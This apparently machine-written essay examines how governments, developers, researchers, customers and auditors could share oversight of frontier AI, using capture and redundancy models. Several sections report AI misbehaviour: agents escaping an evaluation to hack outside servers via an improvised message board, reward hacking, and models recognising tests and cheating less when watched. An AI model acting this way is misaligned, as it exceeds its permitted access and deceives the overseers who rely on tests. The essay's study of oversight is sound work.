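# Overseeing advanced AI through several institutions: governments, companies, researchers, customers and auditors

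## What overseeing advanced AI involves and who takes part

Overseeing advanced AI means setting requirements for companies that build the most capable AI systems, checking what they do, and being able to correct or stop them. Governments write laws and test some models before release, and developers test their own systems. Academics and independent laboratories test the systems from outside the companies. Large customers and insurers look for evidence before signing contracts, and a young auditing industry has begun to inspect the companies' records and practices.

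This system of oversight is new and still changing. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies. On 3 December, the White House published pledges by six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Each promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

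### The basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and frontier AI developers are the firms that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a frontier model in the summer of 2026, but a Waymo driverless car was not, because it only drives.

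Oversight consists of setting requirements, checking whether they are met and correcting failures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, provides part of this. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The central document is the safety framework, a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear.

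An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own (Sabin, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, 2026).

An audit is broader than an evaluation. It is a structured check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and ends in a reported conclusion. It may draw on evaluation results, interviews with staff, training records and the documents behind a decision to release a model. In an early example, METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its AI. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also warn against "abstraction error", which here would mean taking a good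 score on one component as proof that the whole company is safe.

An audit is supposed to produce assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true, for people who cannot check it themselves. For example, an insurer that has never inspected a model might offer better terms to a business building on it because a competent auditor has inspected it. If the auditor was careless, the insurer may still be confident, but that confidence isn't justified and so isn't assurance.

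### Five tasks

Any system of control needs a standard, a way of observing and a way of correcting. A thermostat has all three. Oversight of companies is harder because people have to interpret what they observe, and because the standard itself may be wrong. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, a general account of how regulators enforce rules, divide enforcement into detecting bad behaviour, developing responses to it, applying those responses, assessing whether they worked, and modifying them. For frontier AI a slightly different division is more useful, one that begins with the rule and separates having information from understanding it:

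1. Setting requirements. Somebody decides what a developer must do, such as testing each new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.
2. Getting information. This may mean test results, logs, incident reports, interviews or direct access to the model.
3. Judging the information. A strange result may be a danger sign or a quirk of the test, and somebody has to decide which.
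4. Acting on the judgement. The developer may fix the fault, delay a release or stop a training run, and a regulator may fine it. Stop authority is the recognised power to halt training, release or use.
5. Revising the requirements afterwards, in the light of what went wrong or what has changed.

Revision is easy to neglect, but rules for frontier AI can quickly become outdated. Some apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, the computation used to build a model. This was a reasonable proxy for capability until developers learned to get better results by using more computation when the model answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this shift may undermine such thresholds. Governments also face what Singer and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting before the science is settled may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may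 leave the public exposed. SB 53 is an attempt to ease this dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence now that later rules can use.

The December pledges cover the five tasks unevenly. The companies will each form a team to monitor model safety, bring in the auditor, publish a timetable for technical safety controls and have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. These commitments include a fair amount of requirement-setting, information and judgement, but they leave it to the company that receives a bad finding to act on it.

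### Who takes part

Five groups do most of the overseeing. The table gives the usual position of each, and individual bodies depart from it.

| Group | What it can see | What it wants | What it can force | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | What the law makes companies report, and models that developers submit for testing | Public safety, but also economic and strategic advantage | Binding rules, fines, the handover of documents | Too few specialists, and laws that take years |
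| Companies (the developers) | Nearly everything about their own systems, including unreleased ones | Sound products, speed and market share | An immediate halt to their own training, testing or release | They judge their own work under commercial pressure |
| Academic and other independent researchers | Public products and documents, sometimes early or deeper access | Knowledge, publication, reputation | Nothing directly; they can publish and embarrass | They depend on companies for access and cannot afford to rebuild the systems |
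| Customers, with their insurers and investors | How the product behaves in their own use, and whatever a contract entitles them to | Reliable products, predictable losses, a return | Contract terms, or a refusal to buy, insure or invest | They can rarely check safety claims, and harm to strangers may cost them nothing |
| Auditors | Confidential records, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | Fees or funding, and a name for rigour | A critical conclusion, or the refusal of a favourable one | The audited company often pays and controls access |

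Companies can see the most of what their AI systems are doing and can act fastest. In Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), a White House official argued that companies have the most expertise and are fully able to throttle their own models if they find the situation so dire. But they may lack the incentive to do so. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

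Governments see less of AI development than the companies doing it, but they can legally compel those companies to cooperate. In August 2026, for example, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Public bodies can also do technical work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

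The remaining groups depend mostly on others to act on their findings. A researcher who breaks a safeguard can publish the result, and an insurer can refuse coverage. Some insurers already exclude all AI-related harm from their policies, which protects the insurer but gives the developer very little information about what to fix.

The five groups overlap. METR, for example, acts as an independent researcher when it publishes its own tests and as an auditor when it reviews a company's risk report. Both count as third-party work because METR is neither the developer nor its customer. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, also lists computing hardware suppliers, standards organisations, international bodies, civil society and the media as actors that can shape AI. These other actors matter here mainly when they give one of the five groups a standard, information or a reason to act.

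### Why frontier AI is hard to oversee

Much of the important information is confidential. Developers disclose only part of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the model's results on internal tests. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model might help build a weapon, or of exactly how a safeguard works, would be useful to an attacker. Outsiders cannot get the missing information by building a copy, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public, so researchers who test only public products may not learn what the most capable models can do.

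AI companies keep changing the model, the software around it and the tools it can use, often without giving outside assessors a chance to look again. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Most outside assessments so far have examined a system at only one point in time.

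Few people have the skill to judge these systems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. People with that knowledge tend to come from the companies or know people who work there. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, says that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. The connection doesn't show that the investigation was biased, but it does show how small the pool of qualified people is.

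Skill alone may not be enough, because a model can behave differently depending on who is testing it. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The average effects were small, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not, which makes the behaviour harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

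AI products can harm people who never bought them. Someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image had no contract with the developer and no chance to choose a safer supplier. Economists call this a market failure because the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to others, so the seller has too little reason to reduce that harm.

AI can also cause harm before it becomes a product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of the technology company Modal Labs. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so customers had no chance to refuse to buy it, and a check at release would have come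 too late. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

### The test for any arrangement

One practical test of any set of overseers is whether someone would find a serious problem, understand it, and pass it on to a person with the power to act, and whether that person would act in time.

The OpenAI incident shows that noticing a problem isn't enough to stop it. According to Sabin, about a month before the first alarm, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a software tool, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI had the best view of the danger and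 could have stopped the test immediately, but it missed the danger. An outside auditor with full access would have helped only if it had interpreted the same signs differently and had someone to report to. An annual audit would have come months too late.

OpenAI has since written that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The signals were harder to judge at the time, because a test of hacking ability is meant to produce hacking, and staff who stopped every run at the first odd event would complete very few tests.

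The incident still has more than one possible explanation. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, gives the default explanation that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that current training methods can give agents their own goals and lead them to deliberately break safety instructions and cover up what they have done. OpenAI's investigation offers some support for looking at training, since it found that models had sometimes been rewarded for exploiting flaws in their environment. An overseer who accepts only the cybersecurity explanation will ask for tighter security around the test, but may leave unchanged the training that taught the agents to look for gaps in that security.

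## Why a single overseer is not enough

During the OpenAI incident, much depended on one group of people interpreting the signs correctly. Giving all five tasks to one strong government agency would be better than leaving each company to oversee itself, but a single agency can lack information, come to serve the companies it oversees, or abuse its power. These problems need different remedies, not all of which involve adding a second overseer.

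### The case for one strong agency

The best reason to want a single agency is clear responsibility. If five bodies watch a company and something goes wrong, each can say it expected another to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations give away control of AI one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to refuse, and that nothing connects the people who build AI systems with those who check them and those who could stop them. The paper calls for an identifiable person behind every consequential decision who can explain it afterwards.

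A single agency would also keep scarce experts together. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in high-risk industries. Public bodies did more of the checking themselves where outsiders could be seriously harmed, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

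Frontier AI looks more like aviation on all these counts. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of public employees to audit it. They didn't measure which regimes worked best, so their comparison is evidence of how governments oversee dangerous industries, not of how well that oversight works. Still, a country that can recruit only two hundred suitable people would probably do better to put them in one agency than to spread them over five that each lack someone essential.

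One agency can also act faster than several that have to agree. After OpenAI wiped the message board its agents had been using and rebuilt the service behind it, the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting, which might be too little time for five regulators to arrange a first call.

Finally, a company can't shop around for the most lenient overseer if there is only one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for private auditors partly to prevent this. Any arrangement with several overseers needs another way to provide the advantages of a single agency.

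### Dispersed knowledge

The argument from dispersed knowledge has three premises:

1. Judging whether a frontier system is safe takes technical, legal, commercial and field information.
2. Different people hold these kinds of information.
3. Much of it arrives late, or not at all, when somebody tries to collect it in one place.

If all three are true, a single body will miss some problems that others could have found. Suppose an AI system that writes a hospital's discharge letters starts leaving out warnings about medicines after an update. The nurses notice some odd letters. The developer's engineers know what changed in the update, its sales team knows which other hospitals have the same version, and the hospital's lawyer knows whether anyone has to report the fault. None of them knows enough to recognise that the problem is national.

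Something similar happened after OpenAI disclosed its incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found break-ins by its own models, three at first and later a fourth. Anthropic already had these records but didn't search them for break-ins until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to.

But this may only be an argument for many sources of information, not for many overseers. A tax office can check incomes it never observes by making employers and banks report figures and comparing them. An AI agency could require incident reports from developers, hospitals and cloud companies in the same way. If such an agency had learned of the strange behaviour at OpenAI early on, it could have told Anthropic to search its transcripts much sooner. Somebody has to combine the information, and five bodies that each hold part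 of it may do that less well than one body that holds all of it.

An agency that relies on required reports mostly gets answers to the questions it thought to ask. Tax reporting works because employers and banks know what income is, but no reporting form had a field for AI agents that improvise a message board inside a software tool. Outside researchers with their own ideas about what might go wrong offer some protection when the agency is looking for the wrong problems.

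Dispersed knowledge is therefore an argument for one well-designed agency with many informants, plus some outsiders who are free to study what they like, but not by itself for several regulators. That changes if the informants have a reason to hide things from the agency or the agency has a reason to ignore what they tell it.

### Capture

A company can capture its regulator through ordinary familiarity, without bribery. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) starts from the fact that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company capture the regulator.

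*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) drew on an earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they dealt with few companies, covered a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors and recruited from the industry. An overseer of frontier AI would probably meet all four conditions. Rotating inspectors makes capture harder but also hinders cooperation, and there may not be enough qualified people to rotate.

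Their model treats enforcement as a repeated game, with figures for a polluting firm that they take from John Scholz. If the firm cooperates and the regulator is flexible, the firm removes 100 tons of sulphur a year at a cost of $2 million. If the firm evades the rules and the regulator stays flexible, it removes 50 tons and pays $1 million. If the regulator gets strict with the evading firm, it removes 75 tons and pays $3 million. An honest regulator therefore answers evasion with strictness. A captured regulator also weighs the firm's costs:

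captured payoff = (1 − α) × public payoff + α × firm's payoff

Here α runs from 0 (no capture) to 1 (complete capture). Suppose that strict enforcement removes 25 tons, which is worth $3 million to the public and costs the firm $2 million. The regulator will let the evasion pass once 2α is more than 3(1 − α), which happens when α rises above 0.6. A regulator can reach that point without taking any money, by coming to care somewhat more about the firm's bills than about the public's air.

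A little capture can even be useful. A regulator that gives some weight to a company's costs is less likely to demand more of a company that is already cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite think the public should want this kind of capture, and should worry about the kind in which the regulator tolerates cheating.

Their remedy is tripartism, which brings in a third party such as a union or an environmental group. The group sees everything the regulator sees, joins the negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company. In a factory, for instance, an elected safety representative would accompany the inspector and get a copy of the report. If the inspector let a dangerous machine keep running, the representative could take the company to court. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, analyse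 a milder version, in which the regulator may side with industry but watchdog groups can try to change the proposed rule at a public hearing.

A simple calculation shows why extra parties might help. Let G be what silence about a problem is worth to a company, and let b be the cost of buying the silence of one overseer that could expose it. If there are n such overseers, and the company has to buy them all, silence doesn't pay when:

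n × b > G

Suppose a company gains $50 million (G) by hiding a problem and must spend $12 million (b) to win over each overseer. With one overseer, it spends $12 million and comes out $38 million ahead. With four, it spends $48 million and still gains $2 million. With five, it would have to spend $60 million, which is more than it would gain, so it does better to admit the problem.

Oversight by several institutions works only if each one has the evidence and can speak out without the others' agreement. If only one of the five sees the test logs, a company that wants to hide what is in them has to buy off only that one.

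Having several overseers also fails if one party pays them all. Suppose all five get their budgets from the same industry fund. The company then has to win over only the fund's director. If that costs $12 million, buying the overseers' silence is cheap again, and adding more overseers paid by the same fund won't change that. If the company itself pays them, it may not need to spend anything extra, because each overseer already wants next year's contract.

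In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), the economists Laffont and Martimort assume that regulators are self-interested and will offer to hide things for a price. A government can prevent such deals by making honesty more profitable than collusion, but that is expensive. They show that splitting tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can ease the problem, because each regulator then has less freedom to do harm.

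For example, a regulator that sees both a model's alarming test results and the company's sales forecasts knows roughly what its silence is worth to the company and can demand a bribe to match, while one that sees only the test results has to guess. Laffont and Martimort's result holds if each regulator plays safe by offering a deal that the company would accept whatever it is hiding. *Transaction Costs, Institutional Design and the Separation of Powers* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) argues that a single agency has another disadvantage, because interest groups coordinate their influence better when they all deal with the same agency.

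Splitting the information conflicts somewhat with tripartism, which gives the third party all the information the regulator has. Tripartism looks safer for frontier AI, because a regulator that has only part of the information has less to sell but may also fail to recognise a danger.

A defender of the single agency could point out that raising b works as well as raising n. One overseer that costs $60 million to buy deters the company in the example just as well as five that cost $12 million each. The defender could therefore propose paying one agency's staff well and barring them from jobs at the companies for a few years, which would avoid the complications of using several overseers.

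Nobody knows in advance how large a bribe an overseer would accept, and having several overseers protects against misjudging one of them. Ayres and Braithwaite also point out that some people, such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, would refuse any bribe. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them includes such a person, and then the company has wasted its money bribing the rest. If every group did accept a bribe, their members would have a reason to replace their leaders or start a new group.

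The size of G is a more serious problem, and it affects both approaches. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. For a company with commitments on that scale, avoiding a long delay might be worth $5 billion. At $12 million each, it would take 417 overseers to make buying their silence unprofitable. Oversight of frontier AI therefore shouldn't rely on bribes becoming too expensive, but on overseers who refuse them and on companies not knowing who else might talk.

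Public-interest groups have faults too. A group may prefer a dramatic fight, which brings in members and donations, to a dull agreement that works. Scholz studied workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that Scholz measured involvement by counting complaints, which weak enforcement may have caused, and that a right to complain is far less than a place in the negotiations. Their reply is fair, but it isn't evidence that tripartism works, and they call their own case "purely theoretical".

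Capture is the best reason to have several overseers. Good design can make an agency harder to capture, but if the design fails, someone outside the agency has to notice and be able to act.

### Concentrated power

An overseer can be captured and become too soft on companies, but it can also have too much power over everyone else. An agency that alone decides which frontier models companies may train and release has a say in who gets to use them and for what. It also sees every developer's secrets. As businesses, governments and armies come to rely on these models, whoever controls AI oversight gains power over them too. No country can guarantee that its officials will always be honest, so giving one agency this power without a check is dangerous.

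A government might delay a model's release because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president, and cite a classified safety finding as the reason. It might approve a dangerous model because its own security services wanted it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that governments rely on companies they regulate to help run their own operations, and sometimes for investment and taxes, so safety won't be their only motive. A private auditor would have similar power if insurers refused to cover any model it hadn't approved.

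However, democracies already have ways of controlling powerful agencies. Courts hear appeals, legislatures set budgets and voters remove governments. Few people think a country should have several central banks, even though a central bank has great power over the economy.

Courts and legislatures can check a single agency only if they can find out whether it is telling the truth. If the agency employs everyone who can test a frontier model, a judge who doubts its safety finding has no independent expert to consult. The danger of concentrated power is therefore a reason to bind the agency by law and keep independent experts outside it, but not a reason to create a second regulator.

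More regulators could make the danger worse. If five bodies can each block a release, a vindictive government needs to control only one of them. If all five have to agree, the power to block is harder to abuse but also harder to use in an emergency. Spreading the power to investigate and publish is safer, because a body that misuses it can embarrass a company but can't shut it down.

### Polycentric governance

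The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying places where many authorities share the work of governing. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she describes a polycentric system as one with several authorities at different scales, each with considerable independence to make rules in its own domain.

Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in American cities. They never found a large department that was better at serving citizens directly than the smaller ones in the same metropolitan area. Departments also rarely duplicated each other's services, although reformers in the 1950s had thought that cities with dozens of overlapping local governments were chaotic. However, cities did better with only a few providers of crime laboratories and radio communications. Testing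 a frontier model also requires costly equipment and rare specialists, so it may work best with only a few providers. Noticing that a product has started to harm people is more like patrolling a neighbourhood, so many smaller overseers may do it at least as well as one large one.

Independent bodies don't automatically form a system, though. In the original 1961 account of polycentricity, which Ostrom quotes, the centres have to take each other into account, make agreements or have some central way of settling disputes. She adds that people keep cooperating when they can earn a reputation for being trustworthy and believe that most others are complying. She also wants some larger units to deal with free riders and local tyrants and to pay for major scientific work. Oversight of frontier AI already has many centres, but much less to connect them.

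*The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* argues that polycentric systems, which have several centers of authority, are better than top-down ones at using knowledge and giving people the right incentives. Ostrom also takes seriously their possible drawbacks, including inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming of the rules, and leakage, which is when a harmful activity moves to a place with weaker rules. An AI company would cause leakage if it moved a training run abroad to avoid a safety test.

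Climate change is only a partial guide to overseeing AI. Cuts in emissions add up, so a city that insulates its buildings helps even if its neighbour does nothing. But good safety work at four AI developers doesn't make up for a catastrophe at a fifth. Polycentric systems also learn partly by trial and error, which is a reasonable way to improve an incident reporting form but a terrible way to handle an irreversible decision.

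### What to divide and what to keep together

It makes sense to divide some oversight work and keep the rest in one place. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in the most critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could do more familiar work, such as security audits. This would keep the scarcest experts together without making one agency do everything.

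Responsibility can stay clear even when there are many checkers. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, in which somebody asks each station in turn whether to proceed and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Everybody knows who has to answer and what happens if the answer is no. The procedure is tolerable partly because a mistaken "no" usually only delays the launch. Banning a model for a year is more serious, so it makes sense to let several people call a short halt but to require a review before a long one.

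For frontier AI, it would be reasonable to combine one agency that has a clear duty to act with several separately funded bodies that see the same evidence and can go to a court or the public without the agency's permission. If the agency ignored a serious warning, other people would know about it and know whom to blame.

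## How much a second or third check adds

Separately funded bodies are worth paying for only if they catch problems that the main agency misses. A second checker may catch most of what the first missed or almost none of it, depending mainly on whether the two miss things for the same reasons.

### Landau's defence of duplication

Duplication in government looks like waste. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) cites an official count of more than a hundred US federal programmes for surface transport and 82 for teacher quality. It reports that most scholars want to minimise this overlap.

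The political scientist Martin Landau took the other side in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article opens with Landau on an airliner whose rudder was damaged. The pilot landed safely by making other parts of the aircraft do the rudder's work, and Landau thought organisations could be reliable in the same way. The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who had shown that a system with enough spares can be more reliable than any of its parts. Landau's main claim, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's blog post on military procurement, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), is that arithmetic increases in redundancy bring "geometric increases in reliability".

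Landau also argued that an organisation with the fewest possible parts can't detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) applies this to the F-35 fighter. A government that runs only one programme has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, if only one body tests an AI model and finds no problems, outsiders can't tell whether the model is safe or the test is bad.

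### The arithmetic of independent checks

The figures in the following calculations are illustrative, and none of them describes a real overseer. Suppose a new model has 100 serious faults and each checker misses 30% of them. One checker working alone leaves 30. If a second checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's, it misses 30% of those 30, which leaves nine. A third leaves 2.7. If q is the share that each checker misses and n is the number of checkers, then:

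joint miss rate = qⁿ

If three checkers each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the faults. Out of 100 faults, the first checker would find 70, the second would find 21 of those left, the third about six, and a fourth about two.

Extra checkers also raise more false alarms. If each one wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and any one of them can delay a release, three independent checkers will together delay 27% of safe models. This is another reason to let many bodies investigate but only a few impose a long delay.

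A more thorough search doesn't improve the steps that follow it. If finding a problem, understanding it, passing it on and acting on it each work 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. Three independent searchers would raise the first step to 99.9%, but the whole chain would still work only 73% of the time. Acquisition Talk compares such chains to the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because one O-ring seal failed.

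### Common-cause failure

A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines. In 1982, one flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over Indonesia and lost all four. The engines restarted only after the plane had descended below the cloud, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. Because all four engines were taking in the same ash, their failures were not independent, and multiplying four small probabilities together would have wrongly suggested that losing all four was practically impossible.

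Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate parts or checks fail together. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, allows for it by splitting each checker's misses into two groups. A fraction b of them have a cause that affects every checker, so all the checkers miss those faults together. The rest are the checker's own mistakes. The joint miss rate is then roughly:

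bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ

If q is again 0.3 and b is 0.2, one checker misses 30 of every 100 faults. Six of those are faults that every checker misses, and the other 24 are this checker's own mistakes. Additional checkers can catch only the 24. Three checkers together miss about 7.4% of faults, almost three times as many as the simpler formula predicts, and adding more can't bring the rate below 6%.

The table compares this with the independent case and with a case where each checker misses 70% because they relax, knowing that others are checking too.

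| Number of checkers | Independent, each missing 30% | Each missing 30%, with a fifth of misses shared | Independent but relaxed, each missing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% (with nobody else to rely on) |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 49% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 17% |

Three relaxed checkers do worse than one careful checker. Five relaxed checkers do better than the careful one, but only if adding two more doesn't make everyone relax further.

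### What AI overseers share

Much of what outsiders know about a model comes from its developer. If the developer's risk report leaves out a worrying result, a government institute, an auditor and an insurer who rely on that report will all miss it. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee, can partly avoid this problem.

Overseers also share tests. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publicly released parts of its evaluation software, a month after agreeing to collaborate on best practice with its Australian counterpart. Sharing saves small teams a lot of work and probably makes most of them better, but it can also lead them all to miss the same faults. If sharing tests cut each checker's miss rate from 30% to 20% but doubled b from 0.2 to 0.4, three checkers would jointly miss 8.2% of faults instead of 7.4%, even though each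 one missed fewer. It would make sense for teams to share the software but still each write some of their own tests.

Shared staff backgrounds and funders can also lead several checks to miss the same problem. AISI has said its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people know where to look, but they may have learned to worry about the same things as the former colleagues whose work they check. If several research groups depend on one funder, they may all neglect a question that doesn't interest it, even if nobody has captured them.

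The shared cause of error that is hardest to remove is in the models themselves. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, every checker that relies on tests will be falsely reassured in the same way.

Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether its own models treat audits as tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

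One small experiment suggests that a model can behave very differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds, three laboratories that each ran a test as easy to recognise as the version with the added line would all report a cheating rate of about 7%, and readers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

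Models from more than one company have this problem. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Overseers can also monitor what a model does in real use, where there is no test to recognise. However, AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

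In the beta-factor model, b is an average over all faults. For faults that appear only when an AI model classifies its situation as real rather than a test, b may be close to 1 among checkers that rely on tests. If so, ten testing laboratories would catch hardly more of these faults than one.

### Checkers who rely on each other

The relaxed checkers in the table may be acting reasonably. An agency with a small budget, for example, may leave a model to another agency that is already testing it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that this kind of free riding can make a system with more backup less reliable than one with less backup.

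Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studies free riding with a game-theoretic model. A politician chooses how many agencies should do the same job, and the agencies, which have their own policy aims, choose what to do and how hard to work. Duplication can help the politician when the agencies' aims differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency has aims similar to the politician's, and free riding may then make several agencies less effective than one. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the politician can take the job away from an agency.

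For AI, this suggests duplicating the checkers that a government can't fully trust or easily replace. A government could drop a poor private auditor from an approved list, and that threat might keep the auditor honest without a second audit. Its only team of experts in biological weapons would be harder to replace.

Gailmard, in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models several legislative overseers monitoring one agency. Checking is costly, and whatever one overseer finds out reaches the others. At some levels of cost, the overseers check less than would be best for them as a group.

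Adding agencies that share their findings can make an inspection less likely. Suppose that an inspection costs $4 million and that its findings are worth $6 million to each agency that learns of them. An agency on its own would inspect, because it would come out $2 million ahead. Two agencies that share their findings would each prefer the other to pay. If they can't agree on which of them should inspect, the only stable outcome in which both behave alike is that each inspects a third of the time. An agency that waits then gains a third of $6 million on average, the same $2 million as if it inspected. The chance that neither inspects is 44%, and with three agencies the chance that nobody inspects rises to 54%.

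When several institutions could do the same inspection, each may wait for another to do it. A law or an agreement can prevent this at little cost by naming one agency that must do the inspection. The others can then spend their money looking for something else.

### When an extra check adds danger

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure. Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work. Managers may overcompensate, taking more risks because the site seems well protected. A larger force may also introduce a common-mode error (also called a common-cause failure). For example, one of the new guards might be working for the attackers and disable everyone else's defences. If one guard in a thousand would do this,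 a force of 20 has a 2% chance of including such a person, and a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance.

Sagan accepted that these arguments don't prove extra guards useless, only that hiring them needs careful thought. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred to start by analysing the risks. This objection seems weaker for AI, because several bodies testing one model for the same faults are much more like backup parts than guards are. Guards can fight an attacker together, so adding more also makes the force stronger.

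A version of each mechanism could appear in AI oversight. A developer that expects two outside bodies to test its model may test it less thoroughly itself. Each overseer that holds the details of a safeguard also gives attackers another place to steal them from.

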